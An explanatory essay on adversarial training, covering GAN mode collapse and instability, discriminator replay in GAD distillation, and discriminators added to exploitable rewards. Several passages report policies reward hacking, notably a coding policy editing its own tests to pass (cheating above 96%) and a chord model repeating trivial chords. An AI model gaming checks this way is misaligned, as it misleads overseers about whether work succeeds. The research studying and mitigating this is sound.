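If the student improves until it gives A 80% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0. If it overshoots to 95%, B's score rises to 1.56 above A's, and training pushes the student back toward 80%. A frozen discriminator lacks this self-correction. But because the ideal reward depends on the student, it changes after every update, and the real discriminator has to track it using one small batch of answers at a time.

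When the student temporarily stops giving an answer, that answer also drops out of the discriminator's training data. Ma and colleagues at Meta AI and the University of Missouri give the example of a student that switches from making up facts to refusing to answer. The discriminator then trains only on refusals, and it may lose its ability to score made-up facts low before the student returns to them. Image GANs are also prone to this kind of forgetting.

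Their remedy is *replay*, which keeps older samples in the discriminator's training data. They store the 4,096 most recent comparisons, from roughly the last 16 steps, and draw half of each discriminator batch from this pool. The student still trains only on its newest answers. The batch stays the same size, so replay adds no training steps for the discriminator.

In the two-answer example, suppose the stored answers are half A and half B. Mixed equally with the student's current answers, they make the discriminator's student data 35% A and 65% B. The score gap falls from 2.77 to

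$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.65} \approx 2.01$$

so the reward reacts less to one unusual batch.

In this example, replay changes the reward but would not affect the student. GRPO divides each group's scores by their spread, so when only two scores are possible, gaps of 2.77 and 2.01 become the same. With three or more kinds of answer, replay can change the order or relative spacing of the scores, and the student's update changes only when it does, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

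Replay also makes the reward slightly out of date. If the student had reached the teacher's 80% while the stored answers were still half A, the discriminator would score A 0.77 above B and push the student past 80%. The error fades as new answers replace the old ones, which is a good reason to keep the pool small. Ma and colleagues' theory guarantees a more accurate reward only if replay reduces random error by more than the bias it adds, and they assume this condition rather than showing that it holds in training.

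Ma and colleagues tested replay on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, using the GPT-5-Chat answers that Ye and colleagues had released. Three other language models graded the students on four sets of questions. Replay beat ordinary GAD in all 24 combinations of student, grader and question set, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points depending on the student and grader. The 24 results aren't independent, since they share questions and grading instructions, and Ma and colleagues treat them as a check on consistency.

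This experiment is also an outside test of GAD. The Qwen student averaged 42.6 after ordinary GAD and 42.5 after plain fine-tuning when Qwen3.5-27B was the grader, but GAD led by 1.9 points when Google's Gemma 3 was. So part of GAD's measured advantage over fine-tuning depends on which model does the grading.

Ma and colleagues also tracked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's newest one, just before each of its 748 updates. Below 50%, the student's answers were winning more often than the teacher's, which could happen if the student had just found something that the discriminator overrated. Ordinary GAD fell below 50% six times, and GAD with replay did so once. The lowest reading was 41% for ordinary GAD and 46% with replay. These stability figures come from a single run, and the student changes along with the discriminator, so we can't tell from them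 which of the two became steadier. The gains in answer quality rest on three paired runs for each student.

On average, the discriminator still picked out the teacher's answer about 90% of the time, with or without replay, whereas in the ideal GAN it would end up guessing. The students improved but remained easy to distinguish from their teacher, so the theorem about matching the reference data describes the direction of training here much better than its end point.

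### Adding a discriminator to a reward that fails alone

In GAD, the discriminator supplies all of the reward except a small KL penalty. Other researchers add a discriminator to a task reward that policies have learned to exploit.

One such task is live musical accompaniment, where a person plays a melody and a model has to choose each chord before the next note. Earlier systems trained the model on *coherence rewards*, learned scores for how well a sequence of chords fits a melody. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) shows that policies exploit these rewards by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost anything. One musician complained that such a system "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

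Wu and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in collections of pop and folk songs. They added its output to the coherence reward and to a set of rule-based penalties, such as one for long silences. The discriminator is given only the chords. When they also gave it the melody, the policy's chord sequences became less varied, perhaps because the discriminator could memorise particular pairings of melody and chords.

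They measured harmony as the share of time in which the melody note belongs to the current chord. For variety they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of sequences contains. On the test melodies, the results were:

| Training | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real songs only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
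| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. The pattern held over three training runs and with GRPO in place of PPO. Twelve experienced musicians who played with the system rated it as adapting faster and giving them more control than an earlier reinforcement learning system. That earlier system had trained on only one of the three song collections, so the ratings are weaker evidence of the discriminator's effect than the table, whose two reinforcement learning rows differ only in whether they use the discriminator.

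The discriminator needed little retraining, with only 67 updates over 1,000 policy updates. For the first 200 steps, it updated once for every five policy updates. After that, it updated only when the policy's recent chords had earned an average discriminator reward above 1.0, which corresponds to a score of about 0.63 for being real. This schedule stops the discriminator from becoming so good at spotting the policy's chords that its reward no longer guides the policy.

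The discriminator could not prevent exploitation by itself. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule-based penalties, the policy learned to write sequences that weren't valid chord notation, even though the discriminator was still training. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences fixed this. The reward is the sum of three parts, so a large enough gain in one part can offset a poor score in another.

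Multiplying the rewards makes that trade impossible. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used this approach for tasks with a *verifier*, a program that checks whether an output succeeds, for example by running tests on code. They train a discriminator to distinguish the policy's outputs from *demonstrations*, usually written by people, and give the policy the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} D & \text{if the output passes the verifier} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

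where D is the discriminator's probability that the output is a demonstration. A failing output earns nothing however human it looks, and a passing output earns little if the discriminator recognises it as the policy's.

A correct output earns the plain probability D, which lies between 0 and 1, so it never earns less than a wrong output, which earns 0. The logarithm of D/(1 − D), a common reward in adversarial imitation, can be negative. With that reward, a correct output that the discriminator rated at 0.3 would earn −0.85, and the policy would learn to produce wrong outputs instead.

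Damani and colleagues tested the method on a task designed to make cheating easy. The policy must combine a few numbers to reach a target, then return one file with its solution and another with the tests for that solution. It can earn full reward by editing the tests, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the verifier's reward, it quickly learned to do so. Adding a KL penalty towards the starting model left the cheating rate above 96% at every strength they tried. With the discriminator, the cheating rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, almost as high as when the policy trained against tests it could not edit.

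They suggest that the KL penalty failed because it works token by token. A cheating answer can reuse most of the tokens and local patterns of an honest one, so it stays close to the starting model by that measure. The discriminator reads the whole output and can learn that an altered test file is suspicious.

Cheating broke out around step 30 of the discriminator run but soon fell back to nearly zero. The density ratio can explain the recovery. The demonstrations in this task came from another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated too. The ideal discriminator gives cheating a low score once the policy cheats much more often than that. If half of the policy's passing outputs cheat, a cheating output scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, while an honest output scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64.

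If only 1% of the policy's passing outputs cheat, the same arithmetic gives a cheating output a score of 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, so an ideal discriminator would push the policy towards cheating until cheating reached the 10% found in the demonstrations. The actual policy stayed at 1%, possibly because it no longer cheated often enough to learn from the reward, or because the real discriminator never learned such a fine distinction. Damani and colleagues say that the method helps when the demonstrations contain the desired behaviour, but don't claim that it always prevents exploitation.

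The other two tasks show what the discriminator adds when the policy isn't cheating the verifier. In bug fixing, a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning passed more tests but tended to rewrite whole programs, even when instructed not to. The discriminator version raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping its edits about as small as human ones. A policy trained on the discriminator alone also made small edits, but its accuracy didn't improve. Apparently the discriminator could learn what a human fix looks like much more easily than whether it works.

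In story writing, a language model acted as the verifier by comparing each story with a human one. After training against this verifier alone, more than half of the policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. Adding the discriminator raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22% and kept its mix of styles closer to the human one. A different, stronger language model did the final grading, so the wins are less likely to have come from exploiting the verifier.

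This result depended on what the discriminator was given. When it received the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. Damani and colleagues got steadier training by having another model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and giving the discriminator only the summaries. What the summaries include therefore determines which human qualities the policy has to match. They also used replay, drawing half of the discriminator's examples of policy output from recent steps and half at random from all earlier steps, and paused the discriminator's training whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reached 80%. They report that these measures reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

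### Where the correct labels come from

Unlike iterated RLHF, all of these methods retrain their judges without new human comparisons. GAD, the music system and Damani and colleagues' method label each example by its source, so the label can't be wrong. Cooper labels solutions with rules that rarely accept a wrong one. In each case, the policy can fool the judge for a while but can't change the labels the judge trains on next.

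A label of this kind is only as useful as the examples behind it. If a student writes a better answer than its teacher, GAD still ranks the student's answer below the teacher's. The cheating demonstrations were also correctly labeled as demonstrations, but they were bad examples. Damani and colleagues partly avoid the first problem by using the verifier to judge correctness and the discriminator to judge only the manner of the answer.

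*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) applied a similar idea to chatbots two years before GAD. It updates a language model and its reward model in turn, as opponents. The reward model learns to score reference answers above the language model's latest ones while still fitting the original human comparisons, so it can adapt to the changing language model without new annotation.

*Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to image and video generators. Its reward model, GAN-RM, learns to distinguish about 500 chosen images from the generator's output. It then scores ten images for each prompt, and the generator trains to prefer the highest-scoring image over the lowest-scoring one. The cycle can repeat with a retrained reward model. On several automatic measures of image quality, this matched or beat a method trained on a million human comparisons.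 One of those measures, FID, compared the output with the collection that supplied the 500 images, which may have favoured GAN-RM.

Because they have so few reference images, Liu and colleagues also add the generator's highest-scoring images to the reward model's training data as positive examples. This loses some of the safety of labelling images by origin, because if the reward model overrates a flawed image, that image can become a positive example and reinforce the mistake.

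## Why can a generator lose variety even when the discriminator keeps learning?

A discriminator that retrains after every generator update lowers its score for anything the generator makes too often. In theory, this leads the generator to match the full variety of the reference data, but in practice generators often miss some of it. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, reports that complete mode collapse is rare and partial collapse is common. A partly collapsed generator may reuse the same colours and textures in many images, or make several pictures of the same dog from different angles.

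### Around the ring

Metz and colleagues trained a small GAN on points in a plane. The real points formed eight tight clusters around a circle. With ordinary training, the generator put nearly all its points in one cluster at a time, moving from cluster to cluster without ever settling.

The best discriminator's scores show why. Each cluster holds 0.125 of the real data. If the generator makes only points in cluster 1, the best score for that cluster is 0.125/(0.125 + 1), or 0.11, and the best score for the other seven is 1. Training then goes round in a cycle:

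1. The generator's updates push its points away from cluster 1, where scores are now low, and towards a neighbour such as cluster 2.
2. The points start close together, so the derivatives push them all in roughly the same direction and they arrive together.
3. The discriminator retrains. The score for cluster 2 drops to 0.11, and the score for cluster 1 goes back up to 1.
4. The generator moves on again.

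*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) explains this loss of variety. The discriminator processes each example separately, so its gradients don't push the generator to make its outputs less alike. Once the outputs are identical, the generator's updates can't separate them, and the discriminator only moves them together from one point to another.

The generator makes no real progress during this cycle, since its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real data is about 0.50 whichever cluster it occupies. Covering two clusters evenly would reduce the divergence to 0.38, covering four to 0.22, and covering all eight to zero. But each update treats the discriminator as fixed, so it moves generated samples part of the way towards the highest-scoring point, regardless of where the other samples go. Metz and colleagues compared this cycle to rock-paper-scissors,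 where players who keep adjusting to each other's last move may never settle.

### Why the order of moves matters

The GAN objective, $\min_G \max_D V(D,G)$, has the minimum outside and the maximum inside, so the discriminator is optimized against a fixed generator distribution. Swapping the order gives $\max_D \min_G V(D,G)$, in which the generator is optimized against a fixed discriminator.

Suppose the real data is half image A and half image B. In the min-max order, if the generator makes only A, the discriminator scores A at 0.33 and B at 1, and the value function is −0.95. Making both equally lowers the value to −1.39. Lower is better for the generator, so it should make both.

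In the max-min order, the discriminator's safest choice is to score both images at 0.5, because the generator could exploit a higher score for either. Against those scores, a generator that collapses to making only A gets −1.39, the same as one that makes both. If the discriminator scores A even slightly above B, making only A becomes the generator's best response.

Alternating updates don't determine whether training follows the min-max or the max-min order. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that training "often behaves like max min", although min-max is intended. *Multi-Generator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) makes the same argument and mentions a second common explanation, that the Jensen–Shannon divergence itself favours generators that cover only a few modes. The tutorial doubts that any particular cost function is responsible. This view fits the evidence better, since GANs with a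 quite different objective also collapsed in a later experiment in this section.

### Letting the generator anticipate the discriminator

Metz and colleagues proposed a remedy called *unrolling*, which moves training closer to the min-max order. Before each generator update, the algorithm simulates K future updates of the discriminator:

$$\theta_D^{k+1} = \theta_D^{k} + \eta\,\frac{d f(\theta_G, \theta_D^{k})}{d\theta_D^{k}}$$

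Here θ_G and θ_D are the parameters of the generator and discriminator, f is the value function, and η is the step size. The generator then trains to lower $f(\theta_G, \theta_D^{K})$, the value function evaluated against the simulated discriminator. The actual discriminator still takes one ordinary step.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already considered giving the discriminator several real updates before each generator update. Unrolling differs by also calculating how the simulated discriminator would change if the generator changed. On the ring, this reduces the calculated benefit of moving every point to cluster 2, because it includes the fall in cluster 2's score that would follow. Spreading the points out gives the discriminator less to react to. With ten simulated updates, the generator quickly covered all eight clusters and continued to cover them.

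For a harder test, Metz and colleagues stacked three random handwritten digits into the red, green and blue channels of one image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator and used a separate digit classifier to count the combinations that appeared:

| Simulated updates | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Discriminator half its size |
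|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 628 |
| 1 | 65 | 524 |
| 5 | 236 | 732 |
| 10 | 327 | 817 |

Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was small. The dip at one simulated update may be due to chance, because the plain GAN's count of 628 has a standard error of 141. Metz and colleagues chose small networks because larger ones produced all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. The computation per training step also grows in proportion to the number of simulated updates.

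"Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks" reports no obvious difference in visual quality between GANs trained with and without unrolling on small photographs. The paper also tested what the generators could make by taking 1,280 training photographs and searching for the noise input that reproduced each one most closely. Of the four models compared, the one trained with ten simulated discriminator updates gave the closest match for 61% of the photographs, and the plain GAN did so for less than 1%.

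### Judging several samples together

Even with unrolling, the discriminator judges one sample at a time. Salimans and colleagues changed this with *minibatch discrimination*. For each image, the discriminator calculates a set of features, measures their similarity to those of every other image in the batch, and uses the similarity totals as additional input for its final score. Near-identical fakes have unusually high totals, so the discriminator can give them lower scores, and the derivatives now push the generator to make its images less alike.

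Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) used a simpler method in *PacGAN*. They joined m samples, all real or all generated, into one input, and the discriminator gave that input a single score. Only the discriminator's input layer has to grow.

An example with the eight clusters shows why this works. Imagine one generator that leaves out two clusters and divides its output evenly among the other six. A second generator makes all eight, but unevenly, giving four clusters a share of 0.1875 each and the other four 0.0625. If half of the test inputs are real, the best possible discriminator is right this often:

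| Samples judged together | Generator with two clusters missing | Uneven generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 65.6% |
| 3 | 78.9% | 67.2% |

A discriminator given single samples can detect the two generators equally easily. But 44% of real pairs include a point from one of the missing clusters, and the generator that omits those clusters never produces such a pair. Packing therefore penalises a generator more for missing clusters than for uneven ones. Lin and colleagues proved a general result of this kind.

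A discriminator that scores one sample at a time also gives high scores to clusters the generator is missing, but the generator produces no samples there, so it never receives those scores. The scores it does receive show only that it produces its current kinds of sample too often, not which kinds are missing.

Lin and colleagues counted modes on a similar ring, on a grid of 25 clusters and on the stacked digits, for which they also ran a version with a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size:

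| Method | Ring (of 8) | Grid (of 25) | Digits (of 1,000) | Digits, small discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 6.3 | 17.3 | 79 | 79 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 4.3 | 23.8 | 25 | 264 |
| Packs of 2 | 7.9 | 23.8 | 1,000 | 485 |
| Packs of 4 | 7.8 | 24.8 | 1,000 | 667 |

Packing helped in every column. The gain doesn't seem to come from the extra parameters in the larger input layer, since changing the discriminator's width on the grid made little difference. Minibatch discrimination gave erratic results, and Lin and colleagues suspected that it was sensitive to the experimental settings. In the main digit experiment, minibatch discrimination also increased the discriminator's size from about 4 million parameters to 48 million.

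Lin and colleagues' plain GAN found six of the ring's eight clusters, while Metz and colleagues' occupied only one at a time. The rotating collapse is therefore an extreme case that depends on the networks and training settings. Lin and colleagues also tested a Wasserstein GAN, which replaces the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a different measure of distance. It found 314 of the 1,000 digit combinations, and 928 with packs of two. This result counts against blaming the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the loss of variety.

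### How few images can satisfy a discriminator?

Packing and unrolling improve the signal the generator receives, but the discriminator's size sets a separate limit. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator matches the real data if the discriminator has unlimited capacity. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) studied what a discriminator with p parameters can guarantee.

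They measured the distance between two distributions, μ and ν, by how well the best discriminator of that size can separate them:

$$d(\mu,\nu) = \max_{D \in \mathcal{F}} \Big( \text{average of } \phi(D(x)) \text{ over } \mu \;+\; \text{average of } \phi(1-D(x)) \text{ over } \nu \Big) - 2\phi(1/2)$$

The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains every discriminator the network can become by changing its parameters. The function φ replaces the logarithm because the logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches 0. A distance of zero means that no discriminator in the set can do better than giving every input a score of 0.5.

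Now let μ be the real distribution. Draw m images from it at random, and let $\hat\mu$ be a generator that makes only those images, each equally often. Arora and colleagues proved that if

$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

then $d(\mu,\hat\mu) \le \varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$. Here c is a constant, Δ is the largest size φ can reach, L limits how sharply the discriminator's output changes with its parameters, and $L_\phi$ limits how sharply φ changes with its input. In words, a discriminator with p parameters can't reliably distinguish the real data from a generator that makes only about p/ε² different images, ignoring the constant and the logarithm.

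For any one discriminator, the average score over m random real images will probably be close to its average over all real images, as in an opinion poll, and the chance of a large error shrinks very quickly as m grows. A network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators. Once m is large enough, the sample average is likely to be accurate for all of them at once, so none can detect that a generator is producing only those m images.

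Retraining doesn't get around this limit, because it only replaces one discriminator with another from the same set. More training data doesn't help either. The images on the short list don't have to come from the training data, so checking whether the generator has copied its training images wouldn't reveal the problem.

A discriminator with 4.3 million parameters, like the one in the main digit experiment, and an ε of 0.1 would give about 430 million images, again ignoring the constant and the logarithm. Few users would notice that a face generator could make only 430 million faces. And the theorem shows only that such a generator could satisfy the discriminator, not that training would produce one or that a real generator would make so many images.

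### Counting images with the birthday paradox

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many different images real GANs make by looking for duplicates in samples of their output. Duplicates become likely once a sample reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. In a group of 23 people, for example, the chance that two share a birthday is just over 50%, although there are 365 possible birthdays.

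Their test applies this to generated images:

1. Draw a batch of s images from the generator.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to find the 20 closest pairs.
3. Have a person check whether any of these pairs are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches. If about half of them contain a duplicate, the generator makes roughly s² different images.

If N images make up a share ρ of the generator's output, a batch of M images contains a duplicate with probability at least $1 - e^{-M^2\rho/2N}$. If a generator makes every image equally often and a batch of 400 has a 50% chance of containing a duplicate, the generator can make about 115,000 different images. Squaring the batch size gives an estimate of 160,000, which is somewhat too high.

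Arora and Zhang tested DCGAN, an early image GAN, on the CelebA faces. Batches of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time, so they estimated that DCGAN could generate fewer than about 160,000 different faces. The training set had more than 200,000 photographs. A mixture of three DCGANs, which Arora and colleagues had proposed to make training more stable, needed the same batch size to produce duplicates this often. ALI, a design that adds a third network called an encoder, needed batches of about 1,000, which suggests about a million different faces.

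Another test used a GAN trained on small photographs in ten categories. Duplicates appeared in batches of 500 for birds and ships but in batches of only 50 for cars and frogs. That suggests the generator could produce about 2,500 different images each of cars and frogs, while the full dataset has 6,000 photographs per category. The duplicates didn't closely resemble any training image, so the generator wasn't simply copying.

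The estimates of variety are probably too high, because the similarity measure can miss duplicates. They would be too low for a generator that makes a single image 10% of the time and a huge variety otherwise, because it would soon produce duplicates, although making one image that often would itself be a failure. The test also needs sharp images. For bedroom photographs, the closest pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, and such images made up 43 of 900 samples.

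When Arora and Zhang increased the size of the discriminator, the estimated number of distinct faces grew roughly in proportion and then levelled off. This fits the theorem, but a similar experiment by Lin and colleagues gave a less regular result. They drew 20 batches of 1,024 faces for each of four discriminator sizes. From the smallest discriminator to the largest, the share of batches with a duplicate was 100%, 42%, 86% and 65%. Packs of two lowered these shares to 33%, 0%, 0% and 17%, a much more consistent reduction than a larger discriminator gave.

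### Does scale cure collapse?

These experiments used small GANs from 2016 and 2017. Participants in an online discussion about AI systems that check one another's work disagreed about whether much larger GANs still lose variety. One said that jointly trained models can collapse, as GANs do, but that researchers understand this well. Another replied that systems checking each other would collapse in different ways from GANs, and that even GANs were not understood well enough for anyone to relax if human survival depended on avoiding mode collapse in one. The first then explained that researchers understand that the problem exists, not how to solve it.

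Branwen objected to both positions. He wanted evidence that training at BigGAN's scale doesn't solve the problem, and evidence against the explanation by Brock, who trained BigGAN, that generators drop modes because each training batch has too little variety.

His main argument, in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, is that GANs become unstable because developers train models that are too small on too little data. He cites BigGAN's run on 300 million images and the work of Tensorfork, an informal group he belonged to. The group combined all its image collections into one set of about 110 million and trained BigGAN on it without instability, although the images were still not very good.

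This is evidence about stability, which is separate from variety. Lin and colleagues' plain GAN finished training on the ring and still missed clusters. Branwen's essay also lists favoring quality over coverage as an advantage of GANs, since most users would rather have good samples from most of the distribution than poor samples from nearly all of it. That may be true for many uses, but Branwen is conceding that a GAN may leave out part of the distribution.

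The small experiments give his position some support. Metz and colleagues' larger networks found all 1,000 digit combinations, and Arora and Zhang's generators became more varied with larger discriminators, up to a point. The theorem implies that a larger discriminator allows less collapse, but it doesn't specify a size at which the limit disappears. Settling the dispute would take a birthday test, or something like it, on a GAN trained on hundreds of millions of images.

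### Missing variety in fast image models

Some newer evidence comes from large image generators, although not from GANs trained from scratch. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, studied fast "students" that developers had distilled from slower diffusion models. Benchmarks usually test one image per prompt, and the students often match or beat their teachers on them. Wang and colleagues instead drew 256 images per prompt and calculated the probability that at least one of k images would pass:

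$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - (1 - q(x))^k\big]$$

where q(x) is the probability that a single image passes on prompt x. Suppose a teacher passes 20% of the time on every prompt, while its student passes 60% of the time on half the prompts and never on the rest. With one image, the student wins by 30% to 20%. With eight, the teacher wins by 83% to 50%, because extra attempts can't help the student on prompts where it never succeeds.

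Wang and colleagues compared five students with their teachers on four benchmarks, using the best score among k images where the benchmark gave a graded score. Every student led when k was 1, but the teacher overtook it by k = 256 in 16 of the 20 comparisons. They also measured variety among images from the same prompt using CLIP, a network that places images with similar content close together. On three prompts that SD3.5-Large and its student both always got right, the teacher's images were on average 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as the student's.

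To control for differences between the students other than their training loss, Wang and colleagues distilled one teacher, FLUX.1-dev, into the same four-step student design with three different losses. ADD uses adversarial training against real images. DMD2 combines adversarial training with a distribution-matching loss, which lowers the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. MeanFlow has no discriminator and teaches the student to follow a shortened version of the teacher's path from noise to image.

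The DMD2 student's best score among 64 images improved at first and then got worse as training progressed, while its images became much more alike. The ADD student's best score peaked early and stayed below the teacher's, and its variety was fairly stable but well below the teacher's throughout. The MeanFlow student kept nearly all of its variety, and its best score improved throughout training and finished above the teacher's.

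Wang and colleagues attribute the lost variety to objectives that reward concentrating on the most likely outputs. The KL divergence in the distribution-matching loss shows how this can happen. A student that leaves out half of the teacher's range and copies the rest in proportion has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69. A student that covers the teacher's full range but puts 10% of its images in a region where the teacher puts only 0.001% has a divergence of about 0.83. The loss therefore penalizes the student more for making a tenth of its output bad than for leaving out half of the variety.

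The controlled comparison used only one teacher, and its benchmark scores do not capture every kind of variety. The two adversarial methods also used real images as reference data, so part of their difference from the teacher may come from differences between the teacher's images and real ones. Still, adversarial training did not preserve variety in these large, modern models, so scale has not solved the problem, at least for distillation.

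### Losing variety to an accurate judge

Chatbots also lose variety after RLHF, and this is often called mode collapse too. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on Branwen's website, collects examples of chatbots writing in a recognisable house style, steering poems towards rhyme when users ask for none, and struggling to produce random numbers. Raising the temperature, a setting that normally makes a model's word choices more random, has little effect. Asking for many answers and keeping the best one therefore helps less, which is the weakness that pass@k measures in image generators.

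In a GAN, variety is part of the target, and collapse means that training has missed it. In RLHF, the target itself can favour a narrow range of answers, even when the reward model makes no errors. Suppose ten good answers to a prompt are equally likely under the supervised model. An accurate reward model scores them 0.01 apart, from 0 to 0.09. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers would prefer an answer to the next one down 50.25% of the time, so the difference is practically meaningless. The policy that earns the most reward after the KL penalty nevertheless depends heavily on the penalty's coefficient β:

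| β | Share of the best answer | Share of the worst answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 0.008% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | Practically 0 |

Narrowing ten equally likely answers down to one gives the policy a KL divergence of only log 10, or about 2.3 nats, from its starting point. With a β of 0.001, the penalty for this lowers the reward by 0.0023, while the average score rises by 0.045. A refresh with equally accurate labels would give the answers the same scores, so training would not push the policy to restore the other nine.

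Training usually stops before a policy reaches this ideal, so the arithmetic shows that training pushes toward less variety, but not how much variety a chatbot loses. Two recent experiments described earlier measured the loss directly, and Wu and colleagues' chord sequences and Damani and colleagues' stories became less varied when the policies trained without a discriminator. Neither experiment had a perfectly accurate judge, so some of the lost variety may have come from policies exploiting the judge's errors.

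### Is mode collapse related to overoptimisation?

A generator can collapse without exploiting its judge, so the overoptimisation researcher who thought GAN mode collapse was largely unrelated to overoptimisation was right in one important respect. In the ring experiment, 98.2% of the plain GAN's points were close enough to a real cluster to count as high quality, but the generator missed nearly two of the eight clusters on average. The missing clusters would increase the Jensen–Shannon divergence but would not lower a score for each point's quality.

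The same applies to the gold reward in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, which scores each answer separately. A policy that gave one excellent answer every time would get a high gold reward. Their curves can therefore show where answers start to get worse, but not a loss of variety among equally good answers.

Loss of variety and exploitation of the judge can still make each other worse during training. Wolf and colleagues' policies couldn't recover from overoptimisation once they had lost their variety. Loss of variety can also lead to exploitation, because even a judge that is still retraining learns only from the outputs it receives. If a student stops giving a bad answer for a while, its discriminator may no longer score that answer low. Ma and colleagues' replay addresses this problem.

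## Why is the joint training unstable, and what does stability cost?

A GAN's images can become less varied while training runs smoothly. Training can also fail more visibly, when the two networks oscillate without converging or when image quality suddenly collapses partway through a run. Retraining the discriminator is part of the cause, since each network trains against an opponent that changes in response. Restricting the discriminator can stabilize training but may make the images worse.

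### A GAN small enough to work by hand

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) analyzes a GAN with one parameter in each network. Every real sample is the number 0. The generator always outputs its parameter, θ, and the discriminator gives any number x the score ψx, where ψ is its parameter. Training should end at θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator scores every number the same.

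In their sign convention a high score marks a sample as generated, the opposite of the convention in the original GAN. Real samples always score 0, so with a linear loss the value function is simply the score of the generator's output, ψθ. The discriminator's updates raise it and the generator's updates lower it. If both networks update at the same time with a step size of 0.1, then

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - 0.1\,\psi, \qquad \psi_{\text{new}} = \psi + 0.1\,\theta$$

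Starting from (θ, ψ) = (1, 0), the pair moves to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), then (0.97, 0.299). Substituting the rule into θ² + ψ² gives 1.01(θ² + ψ²), because the cross terms cancel. The squared distance from the solution therefore grows by 1% at every step, and the pair spirals outwards.

The generator passes through the correct value, θ = 0, between steps 15 and 16. By then the discriminator's slope ψ has grown to about 1.08, which pushes the generator past 0. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, which takes about as many steps again. After 63 steps the pair has circled the solution once, and θ is about 1.37.

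Smaller steps slow the outward drift but never reverse it. Mescheder and colleagues proved that with infinitely small steps the distance would stay constant. Real GANs usually update the two networks in turn, which removes the drift but not the circling. With a step size of 0.1, the distance then stays between 0.98 and 1.03 however long training lasts.

The trouble is that ψθ is zero whenever θ is zero, so when the generator has matched the data, the discriminator gains nothing by flattening its slope. One remedy is to charge the discriminator for having a slope at all. Mescheder and colleagues subtracted a *gradient penalty* of (γ/2)ψ² from its objective, where γ sets the strength. The discriminator's update becomes

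$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \psi + 0.1\,(\theta - \gamma\,\psi)$$

With γ = 1, the pair spirals in:

| Step | Squared distance without a penalty | Squared distance with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 1.64 | 0.016 |

A stronger penalty helps only up to a point. At γ = 2 the circling disappears and the distance eventually shrinks by about 10% per step. At γ = 10 it shrinks by only about 1% per step, because the penalty holds the slope so close to zero that the generator gets a weak signal. Engineers later found a similar trade-off when training GANs on photographs.

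Mescheder and colleagues argued that photographs cause the same problem as the single real point at 0. Real photographs occupy a very thin part of the space of all possible pixel combinations. A discriminator can have a slope pointing away from that part without making any errors on real images, and the slope pushes the generator off the data. Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalising the slope, on either real or generated images, makes training converge for a wide class of GANs if the generator can match the data exactly and training starts close to the solution. In their experiments on photographs, including all 1,000 ImageNet categories, training without a penalty quickly led to mode collapse, and a penalty on real images alone kept it stable.

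### A discriminator too good to learn from

Goodfellow and colleagues' theorem suggests training the discriminator as well as possible before each generator update, but in practice the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator improves. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) tried to explain why in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*.

Researchers trained an early image GAN, DCGAN, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even against the generator from 25 passes, whose images were remarkably good. If the real and generated distributions had overlapped in the way the theorem assumes, no discriminator could have separated them perfectly.

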